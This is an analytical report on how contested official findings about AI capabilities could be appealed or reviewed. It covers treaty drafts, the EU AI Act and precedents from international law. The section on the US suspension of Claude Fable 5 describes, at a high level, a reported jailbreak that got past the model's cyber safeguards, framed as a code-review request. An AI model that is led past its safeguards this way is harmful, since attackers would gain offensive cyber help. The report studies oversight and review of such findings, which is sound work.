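# Appeals and independent review of contested international AI capability findings

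## What an AI capability finding is and who would contest it

An international agreement on artificial intelligence could oblige its parties to stop training a system once it has a specified dangerous capability. Training is the computation that turns large amounts of data into a working AI model, and more of it generally produces a more capable model. Someone would have to decide when a model had reached the specified capability. If training had to stop, the developer might lose its investment, or at least its lead, and its home state might fall behind a rival. Other states might object that the decision came too late or not at all. No agreement of this kind appears to have been in force in late 2026, but there are draft treaties, there have been disputes over particular models, and lawyers have long experience of appeals in fields such as world trade, UN sanctions, anti-doping and foreign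 investment.

A *capability trigger* is a level of AI capability, fixed in advance, that obliges the parties to halt or restrict training once a system reaches it. A *capability finding* is an official decision on whether a given system has met the trigger, and a *negative finding* is a decision that it has not. An institution called the *declaring body* makes the finding, and a separate institution, the *review body*, hears challenges to it. A state can accept a trigger and still dispute a finding. The parties negotiate the trigger in general terms, before anyone knows whose model will reach it first. The finding applies those terms to one model and one developer, based on whatever evidence the declaring body has by then.

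In a hypothetical case, the parties have agreed that training must stop once a model's true success rate on a certain class of long research tasks reaches 50%. The declaring body gives a model 20 such tasks. The model completes 13, and the body orders a halt. The developer and its home state say the test was wrong, while a rival state says the halt came too late.

The developer could begin by asking the declaring body for reconsideration. This can be quick, since the same staff know the file and can rerun a faulty test, but it relies on the people who may have made a mistake to correct it. In an independent review, outsiders examine how the declaring body reached its decision. Depending on their mandate, they may only be able to report a fault or send the case back. An appeal takes the case to a separate body, whose binding ruling can annul the finding or sometimes replace it. Legal systems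 define these terms differently, and people often use them loosely. A developer under a halt will mostly care whether somebody new is deciding and whether that person can lift the halt.

### Why a finding is a judgement

Thirteen out of 20 is 65%, well above the trigger. But the trigger concerns the true success rate, the share of tasks the model would complete if given an unlimited number of the same kind, and 20 tasks give only a rough estimate of it. If success on each task is independent of the others, a model with a true rate just under 50% would still complete 13 or more about 13% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% would do so about 2% of the time. The result therefore supports the finding but doesn't prove it. This calculation also doesn't show whether the tasks were a good test of the model. The score would overstate what the model can do if the tasks had leaked into its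 training data, and understate it if the testers gave it poor tools or clumsy instructions.

OpenAI publicly made a judgement of this sort in the summer of 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, defines levels of dangerous capability and the precautions that go with them. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks through flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

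On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a then unreleased model. It based this on the latest few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and continued testing. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, as reported in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra was the first model the company had placed at that level.

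No single item of the evidence that OpenAI described for this step was conclusive. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data, so its staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. These results are striking, but the framework gives no number for "many", and a browser and an operating system are two kinds of target. Someone had to decide that the evidence as a whole met the written definition. A sceptic could have asked for more systems, and a more cautious reader could have said that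 the August results were enough.

"Cannot rule out" and "meets" are also different tests, and an agreement would have to choose between them. In the invented case, the declaring body cannot rule out a true success rate of 50% after seeing 13 successes in 20. It could not confidently do so after seeing 8 either, because a model with a true rate of exactly 50% completes 8 or fewer about a quarter of the time. Halting training whenever the body cannot rule out the capability would therefore stop many models that lack it, while waiting for firm proof would let some models train past the trigger as the evidence comes in. OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to "meets", and it could choose its own precautions in the meantime.

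It could do so because this was a company's finding about its own model. OpenAI wrote the threshold, organised the evaluation, drew the conclusion and decided how to respond. It strengthened safeguards and restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions, with no lasting halt. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the designation, and released the model on 3 September. The episode is good evidence of how hard a capability is to establish, even for people with full access to the model. It is much weaker evidence of how a contested finding would go, because OpenAI both made the finding and was subject to its consequences.

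### What exists between governments

The nearest thing to an intergovernmental arrangement is between the United States and China, and it is new and limited. Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired a first dialogue on AI in the United States in September 2026, according to a Taiwanese press report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. After a summit in Washington later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two announcements side by side. They match closely, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI". A Greek report, InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), noted that the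 White House had given no start date for the channel. It was also unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other.

An incident channel carries warnings after something has gone wrong, whereas a capability finding assesses what a model could do. As worded, the two announcements do not commit either government to accept the other's assessments. Preparations for the next round came closer to the subject of capability findings. The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, expected the two sides to discuss what counts as a "major risk" and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control, and argued that coordination was impossible without a common definition. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should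 stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. A capability trigger would first need shared definitions and test methods.

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but neither the content nor a timetable was available, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The leaders also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The meeting was separate from the dialogue, whose next round the two sides had scheduled for 27 November, according to UDN. It is not clear whether that round took place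 or what came of it.

There are reasons to doubt that these talks will produce a binding finding soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In September, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead does not open its technology to the other side, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This refusal to share technology may be the bigger obstacle, because a declaring body can test a model only if someone gives it access.

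### The dispute clause in a draft treaty

Readers who want a worked-out text have to look outside government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its initial members would be the United States and China, and it could admit others. A Coalition Technical Body would do the technical work under a Director-General, whom the Council would appoint and could recall.

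The draft sets its limits in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, which the technical body may monitor, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict before training what a new model will be able to do, whereas operations are fairly easy to define and count. They also expect a numerical cap to prevent disputes over qualitative language, like those the phrase "many hardened systems" could cause. However, compute is only a proxy for capability, and they acknowledge that better algorithms and data make models trained at the same scale more capable over time.

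Article XIII lets the technical body test the capabilities of models that developers have trained within the limits, to help it decide whether the limits need revising. An alarmingly good result on such a test is not itself a violation of any rule. The Director-General may respond by lowering the compute threshold, immediately if delay would pose a security risk. An emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and each Council member has a veto. The paper justifies continued testing, including of old models, on the grounds that someone may discover a new way of prompting a model that makes it perform much better than anyone had measured.

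A provision in Article IV comes nearer to a capability finding. It lets the technical body pause a training run if monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", until the body considers it safe to go on. The article does not define in advance what counts as worrisome, and it gives the developer no way to contest the pause. The authors' notes do say that any Council member can veto the technical body's rapid decisions. The United States or China could presumably use that veto to keep a run going, but a state outside the Council could not.

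Disputes between states fall under Article XI. A state with a concern about how the agreement is working, including a suspicion that another state is not complying, notifies that state, the Director-General and the Council. The other state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within 5 days. If that does not resolve the matter, the complaining state may ask the Council to adjudicate, and may request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The Council can have the technical body compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend measures. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres.

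The deadlines are short because states might take such actions. Scher and colleagues hope that a procedure running in hours and days will be fast enough for states to wait for the Council's ruling before acting alone, although they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. Their model was the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows up to 10 days for a reply to a request for clarification. They halved that and suggest that even 5 days may be too long. But the article sets no deadline for the Council's ruling.

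Article XI provides no appeal. The Council hears the complaint, decides it and chooses the remedy, and no separate body can correct the result. The Chemical Weapons Convention encourages its parties to refer suitable disputes to the International Court of Justice. The accompanying commentary mentions this, but Article XI has no equivalent. The omission fits the rest of the design, which assumes that Washington and Beijing will trust their own intelligence services more than any common institution. Another layer of review would also delay a procedure meant to be quick enough to keep states from using force.

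Under these rules the invented case would go badly for the developer, since only states may raise a concern. Its home state could raise one, but the timetable in Article XI is written for complaints against another state, and this complaint is against the declaring body. The rival state could use the procedure more easily, by alleging that the home state had let the training run on too long. The home state would then have 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and 5 days to explain itself. If the two states are China and the United States, and the Council has not yet admitted other members, the case then goes to a Council whose only members are the complainant and the respondent.

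## How developers can contest findings about their models today

In June 2026 the US government restricted two AI models on national security grounds. Their developer, the US company Anthropic, disputed the finding behind the restrictions and had the models back in use within three weeks, without a ruling from any court or appeals body. Anthropic had already released the models, so the order limited who could use them but did not restrict training. Even so, the case is the closest precedent for a developer contesting an official finding about what its model can do. The European Union's AI Act sets out a procedure in advance, but it has been little used so far.

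### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of approved partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Both sides accepted that the underlying model was exceptionally good at attacking software, but they disagreed about whether Fable 5's safeguards stopped users from accessing that ability.

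The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, and had told Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the jailbreak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, to help review the flaw. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the agency replied that Fable 5's guardrails could be removed.

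Accounts of Friday, 12 June, differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the requirement as applying "until further notice". Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it had shut both models down worldwide by about 10 p.m.

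Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on Monday, 15 June, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, as Herrera and Nolan understood it. On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

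### The evidence on each side

Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, but he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule he cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, whereas his order covered all foreign nationals.

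Officials said publicly that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything.

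Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the letter before a House committee in July. He told the committee that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He said that assessing models was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also said that such a letter, unlike a licence application, did not need sign-off from other departments. S&P Global's report of the hearing gives no details of the tests.

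Officials had good reasons to act first, but those reasons did not justify keeping the evidence from Anthropic, which ran the model and had already heard about the flaw from Amazon. If the bypass worked as officials believed, anyone with an account could reach abilities that Anthropic itself had considered too dangerous for general release, and every day spent arguing would have helped attackers. A detailed public explanation might also have taught other people the technique.

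Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order, so it had to partly guess what case it was answering. As Anthropic understood it, the technique consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic considered this a narrow jailbreak. A universal jailbreak opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities, and Anthropic said no tester had yet found one for Fable 5. It argued that no company could release a new model if narrow jailbreaks were grounds for a recall.

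Anthropic later published test results to support this. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic was testing its own product, however, and had a great deal of money at stake in the dispute. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, provided some outside support after Anthropic showed her the Amazon report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the model the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report.

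The NSA may have been correct that someone could get past the guardrails, and Anthropic may also have been correct that the results so far were nothing special. In that case, whether the order was justified depends on the standard used to judge it. If the existence of a bypass is enough, the order was justified. If the bypass must unlock abilities that other available models lack, Anthropic's results matter a great deal, and the government would need to show that the technique could do more than the report demonstrated.

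On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the decision. Their letter, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), also asked whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had judged them by the same standard, and what would lead it to lift the order. A developer preparing an appeal would need the same information.

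Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a technique takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort an attack then requires and how easily others could obtain the technique. A government and a developer could then at least identify which score they disagreed about. But the companies drafting the scale would also be subject to it, and a government might want to set the levels itself.

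### How the suspension ended, and what the courts could have done

Negotiation and a new safeguard ended the suspension. Anthropic trained another classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion here means a product reaching the wrong users. The word "now" suggests that the risk had changed, and he did not concede that the original finding was wrong.

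The company also agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols for future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Nobody outside the government had ruled on the finding of 12 June, so the next developer to receive such a letter will not know whether Anthropic's objections were valid.

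One customer, the US legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The case ended without a judgment after access returned, according to a notice from Legion's lawyers, Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). That left legal questions undecided. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, it is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user never receives the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

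The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, which covers appeals under the export rules, lets anyone directly and adversely affected by a bureau action ask the Under Secretary to reconsider it, though some types of action are excluded. If the procedure covers letters like this one, Kessler, who later defended the letter to Congress, would have reviewed the appeal and had to decide whether his own superior had made a mistake. Anthropic does not appear to have appealed.

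Judges are more independent, but their role here is narrow. The Export Control Reform Act, under which Lutnick acted, exempts decisions made under it from the general federal statute on judicial review of agencies. A challenger can mainly claim that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A court could strike down an order on either ground without anyone examining what the model can do.

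US courts can act within weeks, as they did in Anthropic's other dispute with the government that year. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models to spy on Americans en masse or to run weapons that work without human control. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply-chain risk", which kept military contractors from using the models in Pentagon work. Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under another statute, but expedited the case.

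Seventeen days is quick for a court, but the whole Fable suspension lasted about that long. The two courts also reached different results on temporary relief in closely related cases. The San Francisco judge closely examined the government's motives and whether it had followed the required steps. She did not have to rule on a disputed measurement of a model's abilities, which would probably have taken longer and required experts.

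### The procedure in the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models. The Act calls these developers "providers". A unit within the Commission called the AI Office does most of this work. The provisions described here are those of the Act as adopted in 2024.

Article 51 classifies a model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. In the EU, a provider whose model crosses the threshold may continue training but must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

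A provider can contest a systemic-risk classification under Article 52. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition for that classification, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it may submit substantiated arguments that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission is not persuaded, the classification stands. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not suspend the provider's duties in the meantime.

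The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, based on criteria that include the model's size, benchmark scores and number of users. The provider can request reassessment of the designation after six months, but it must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. This process suits a provider whose model has been overtaken by the rest of the field, but it does not help one who thinks the Commission misread the original evidence, because that complaint contains nothing new.

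Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check the provider's compliance if the documents the Office has received are not enough. The Commission may appoint independent experts for the evaluation and may demand access to the model, including its source code. When it demands access, it must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons. The developer therefore knows that a test is coming and roughly what it is for, which Anthropic did not know before the call on 12 June.

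Under Article 93, the Commission may then ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It may also ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about that risk. Although these are called requests, a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers adequate commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The Fable dispute ended similarly, except that the Commission's declaration is a formal decision, while Lutnick's letter left him free to reconsider.

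The Act also borrows procedural rights from EU product-safety law. The authority must state the exact grounds for its decision and tell the company what remedies it has. It must normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond before acting. In an urgent case it may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. An order as sudden as the one of 12 June could therefore happen in Europe too, but the Commission would have to give the developer its reasons and promptly review the order.

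A provider can also challenge a Commission decision by bringing an action for annulment before the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts in Luxembourg, within two months. It can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Either court can annul a decision, and the Act lets judges cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Filing the action does not suspend the decision, but a judge can order a suspension.

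The Commission's power to fine these providers began only on 2 August 2026. We therefore still have to rely largely on the wording of the law to predict how the Commission would treat a well-argued rebuttal, or how the EU courts would review a disputed evaluation.

### The routes compared

The table compares the routes from the point of view of a developer whose model is already under a restriction.

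| Route | Reasons given | Time | Who decides | Restriction meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks with the US Commerce Department | Legal basis in a letter, technical evidence given verbally | 18 days for Fable 5 | The department that issued the order | In force, partly eased after 14 days |
| US courts | Government must defend the order, but may keep secrets from the other side | 17 and 30 days to a first ruling in the supplier cases | Independent judges, with narrow powers over export controls | In force unless a judge blocks it |
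| European Commission | Written grounds and a right to respond | No deadline for answering a rebuttal, six months before a reassessment | The institution that made the finding | In force |
| EU courts | Written grounds, open to challenge | Two months to file, often more than a year to judgment | Independent judges | In force unless a judge suspends it |

The fastest route was also the least independent. Anthropic got its models back by satisfying the department that had restricted them, which meant accepting a stricter classifier and making new commitments. Those terms may have been reasonable for a company losing customers every day, but this is a poor way to find out whether a finding was right, because a developer under that much pressure will often agree to fix a problem it does not believe exists.

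In the invented case, the developer whose model completed 13 of 20 tasks would want to see the tasks and the records of each attempt, and to put its objections to someone other than the testers. Under the EU rules, it could expect written reasons for the finding, but the Commission would hear its first objection, and a court judgment might come after the model was obsolete. Under a letter like Lutnick's, it might not learn the score. Anthropic could rerun the disputed test on eight other models only because it had obtained the Amazon report, and it could not have done so if the finding had rested on a classified source.

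## How closely reviewers should re-examine a technical judgement

Suppose the developer in the invented case obtains the records of all 20 tasks and takes its objections to a separate review body. The reviewers must then decide how much of the testers' work to redo. Lawyers call this the *standard of review*, meaning how closely a review body re-examines the original decision. The standard can determine the outcome, because reviewers may uphold a finding after a light check but overturn it after a thorough one.

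### Three standards of review

Reviewers may check only procedure and legal authority. They would ask whether the declaring body had the power to order a halt, followed the agreed steps, heard the developer and acted in good faith. A few lawyers could do this from the written file in days. They would notice if an official with a stake in a rival company had voted, but would miss nearly every scientific mistake, such as testing a model on tasks that had leaked into its training data.

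Under a stricter standard, reviewers also check whether the evidence supports the reasoning. They trace how the testers got from the scores to the conclusion, and look for gaps, contradictions and omitted results. They need technical advisers who can follow the argument, and probably several weeks, but they don't need to run the model. They can miss a fault that the records don't show, such as clumsy instructions to the model. They also have to accept a wrong conclusion if a competent tester could reasonably have reached it.

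In *de novo review*, reviewers decide the case again without deferring to the first decision, as arbitrators may do in sports doping cases. They need access to the model, their own testers and new tasks, so the review could take as long as the original evaluation. This kind of review can catch the widest range of errors, but it also introduces new ones. A model with a true success rate of 60% would complete 10 or fewer of 20 new tasks about a quarter of the time, and reviewers who relied on that score alone might lift a justified halt.

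### Japan's research whaling

Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice in 2010 over a programme called JARPA II, under which Japan planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpback whales in the Antarctic each year. An international moratorium prohibits commercial whaling, but the whaling convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The two states disagreed about whether JARPA II qualified and about how far the court could question Japan's judgement that it did.

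The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* records that Japan first argued for a light review, in which the judges could ask only whether the decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or made in bad faith. Japan said their role was "to secure the integrity of the process by which the decision is made". Near the end of the hearings, Japan accepted a stricter test from a WTO ruling on hormones in beef. Under that test, the decision had to be objectively reasonable, or "supported by coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence".

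The Court set its own test, asking whether the programme involved scientific research and whether, in its use of lethal methods, its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. Japan had to explain the objective basis for its decision. The judges would not rule on the merit of the research goals, or on whether the programme was the best way to reach them. But they interpreted the words "for purposes of scientific research" themselves, because whether the programme met that description could not depend on Japan's view alone.

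In 2014 the judges accepted that JARPA II broadly involved scientific research and that killing some whales was not unreasonable in itself, but they objected to the numbers. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of the judgment, the minke target was about double that of the previous programme, although the two had much the same aims. By Japan's own calculations, the samples of fin and humpback whales were too small to provide the information it needed. The Court found no sign that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing. Japan had also departed from its plan. It killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks in seven seasons, and its minke catch fell from 853 in the first season to 103 in 2012–13, yet it never revised the targets.

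The Court held by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research. It ordered Japan to revoke them and to issue no more for JARPA II. East Asia Forum's *Why whaling will remain a thorny issue for Australia Japan relations* (2014) reports that Japan had already finished whaling for the season and soon indicated that it would comply.

The judges did not need to know more about whales than Japan's scientists did, because they mostly compared Japan's decisions with its own aims and figures. Experts on both sides agreed that the method for setting the minke sample lacked transparency. *The ICJ Whaling Case*, a law journal article, quotes scientists who praised the approach as a model for separating science from other agendas. Reviewers of a capability finding could likewise compare the declaring body's conclusions with its test plan, but they would have less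 to work with. The Court had seven seasons of catches to compare with the plan, and the case took almost four years, whereas a developer under a halt would be challenging one recent evaluation.

### Hormones in beef

The WTO ruling came from a long dispute over beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The European Communities, as the EU was then known in trade law, had lost an earlier case over its import ban, and the United States and Canada had imposed trade sanctions. In 2003 the Europeans adopted a new ban based on a new risk assessment and said the sanctions should end. A WTO panel, which hears disputes first, found that the science did not support this ban either. The Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, reversed that finding in *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008).

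The Appellate Body held that a panel reviewing a risk assessment must identify the scientific basis for the measure and check that it comes from a qualified and respected source. The panel must then check that the reasoning is objective and coherent, and that the results are strong enough to justify the measure. It must not decide whether the assessment is correct. A government may rely on a minority view if that view is respectable science. The panel may consult advisers on each of these checks, but should not ask them whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

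The panel had gone well beyond this. It consulted six scientists and, where they disagreed, followed either the majority or the opinion it thought most specific and best supported. On the central question of whether the hormone oestradiol damages DNA, it summarised the scientists' views at length but did not discuss the studies the Europeans had relied on. It also failed to address testimony that favoured them. One scientist, Dr Guttenplan, said the Europeans did a thorough job of identifying potential harm, although he thought the evidence that harm occurred was weak. The Appellate Body concluded that the panel had simply chosen what it considered the best science.

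The Appellate Body reversed the panel but did not decide whether the ban was lawful. It thought the panel's analysis was so flawed, and the facts so contested, that it could not make its own finding, so it recommended new proceedings. The appeal took about 20 weeks, and a developer under a halt would have waited that long to learn that the first reviewers had asked the wrong question.

The deference in this case also had a reason that may not apply to AI. The Appellate Body was reviewing a government's own decision, and it wanted to respect the balance between the powers WTO members had given up and those they had kept. A declaring body would have only the powers the parties gave it, so it would have no sovereignty to protect, though the parties might still want reviewers to defer to its expertise.

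### A prohibited merger

An EU competition case, like the invented one, involved a company challenging a central authority. In October 2001 the European Commission prohibited a merger between Tetra Laval, the leading maker of drinks cartons, and Sidel, the leading maker of machines for plastic bottles, as LawFuel reported. The Commission feared that the merged company would use its strength in cartons to dominate the market for bottle machines. A year later the EU's lower court, the Court of First Instance, annulled the prohibition in *Tetra Laval BV v Commission of the European Communities* (2002). The Commission appealed, partly over how closely judges could review such decisions, according to Mondaq.

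In *Commission of the European Communities v Tetra Laval BV* (2005), the European Court of Justice accepted that the Commission had some discretion in economic matters but held that judges must still review how it interprets evidence. They must check that the evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", that it covers everything relevant to a complex situation, and that it can support the conclusions. The court considered this review especially necessary for predictions. The quality of the evidence was particularly important in this case because the Commission relied on chains of cause and effect that reached years into the future.

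The lower court had looked closely at the machines. The Commission claimed that machines for bottling products such as juice formed a separate market, and gave the example of a combined machine for fizzy drinks that could not fill juice bottles. The judges replied that this was far from proving that ordinary bottle-making machines were specialised. The higher court dismissed the Commission's appeal in February 2005, so the annulment stood. The Commission had predicted that the merged company would become dominant by that same year.

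A score of 13 out of 20 measures the model as it is now. If a declaring body instead halted training of a weaker model because it expected the success rate to reach 50% within weeks, it would also need evidence that further training would have that effect.

EU judges have since examined a physical measurement just as closely, annulling the classification of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a carcinogen because of how an expert committee had determined the density of its particles. The higher court approved, according to Chambers' *Titanium dioxide General Court strikes down classification as human carcinogen*. It held that judges may check whether an authority ignored something that could have changed the overall assessment and made the decision implausible.

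How closely judges can look also depends on how the rule is written. *Il n’y a pas de lois, il n’y a que des circonstances*, an article on EU merger law, warns that judges may end up reviewing process instead of substance when the authority may choose case by case which factors count, or when nobody can tell what a legal term means until the authority applies it. Reviewers could therefore re-examine a finding much more closely under a trigger of 50% on a defined class of tasks than under the "worrisome" capabilities in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

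### Grounds and remedies

A challenger has to say what went wrong. The table lists five grounds a developer might raise and shows whether reviewers could act on them under each standard.

| Ground | Example | Procedure and authority only | Reasoning and evidence | De novo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong test version | Testers used tasks from a withdrawn edition | Yes, if the rules prescribe the edition | Yes | Yes |
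| Conflict of interest | A tester also advises a rival developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arithmetic error | Testers counted two failures as successes | Usually no | Yes | Yes |
| Unsupported extrapolation | Testers assumed that success on short tasks carries over to long ones | No | Yes | Yes |
| New evidence | A leak of the tasks comes to light after the finding | No | Only if it undermines the original basis | Yes |

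The hormones case shows how a conflict of interest can arise without dishonesty. Two of the panel's scientists, Dr Boisseau and Dr Boobis, had helped an international committee evaluate the same hormones. The panel asked them to judge the Europeans' risk assessment, which criticised those evaluations. The Appellate Body called both men highly recognised experts, but thought that anyone in their position would naturally tend to defend the earlier work. The Europeans had to show only justifiable doubts about their impartiality, not actual bias. By the same reasoning, whoever designed a disputed AI test should not advise the reviewers on whether it is valid.

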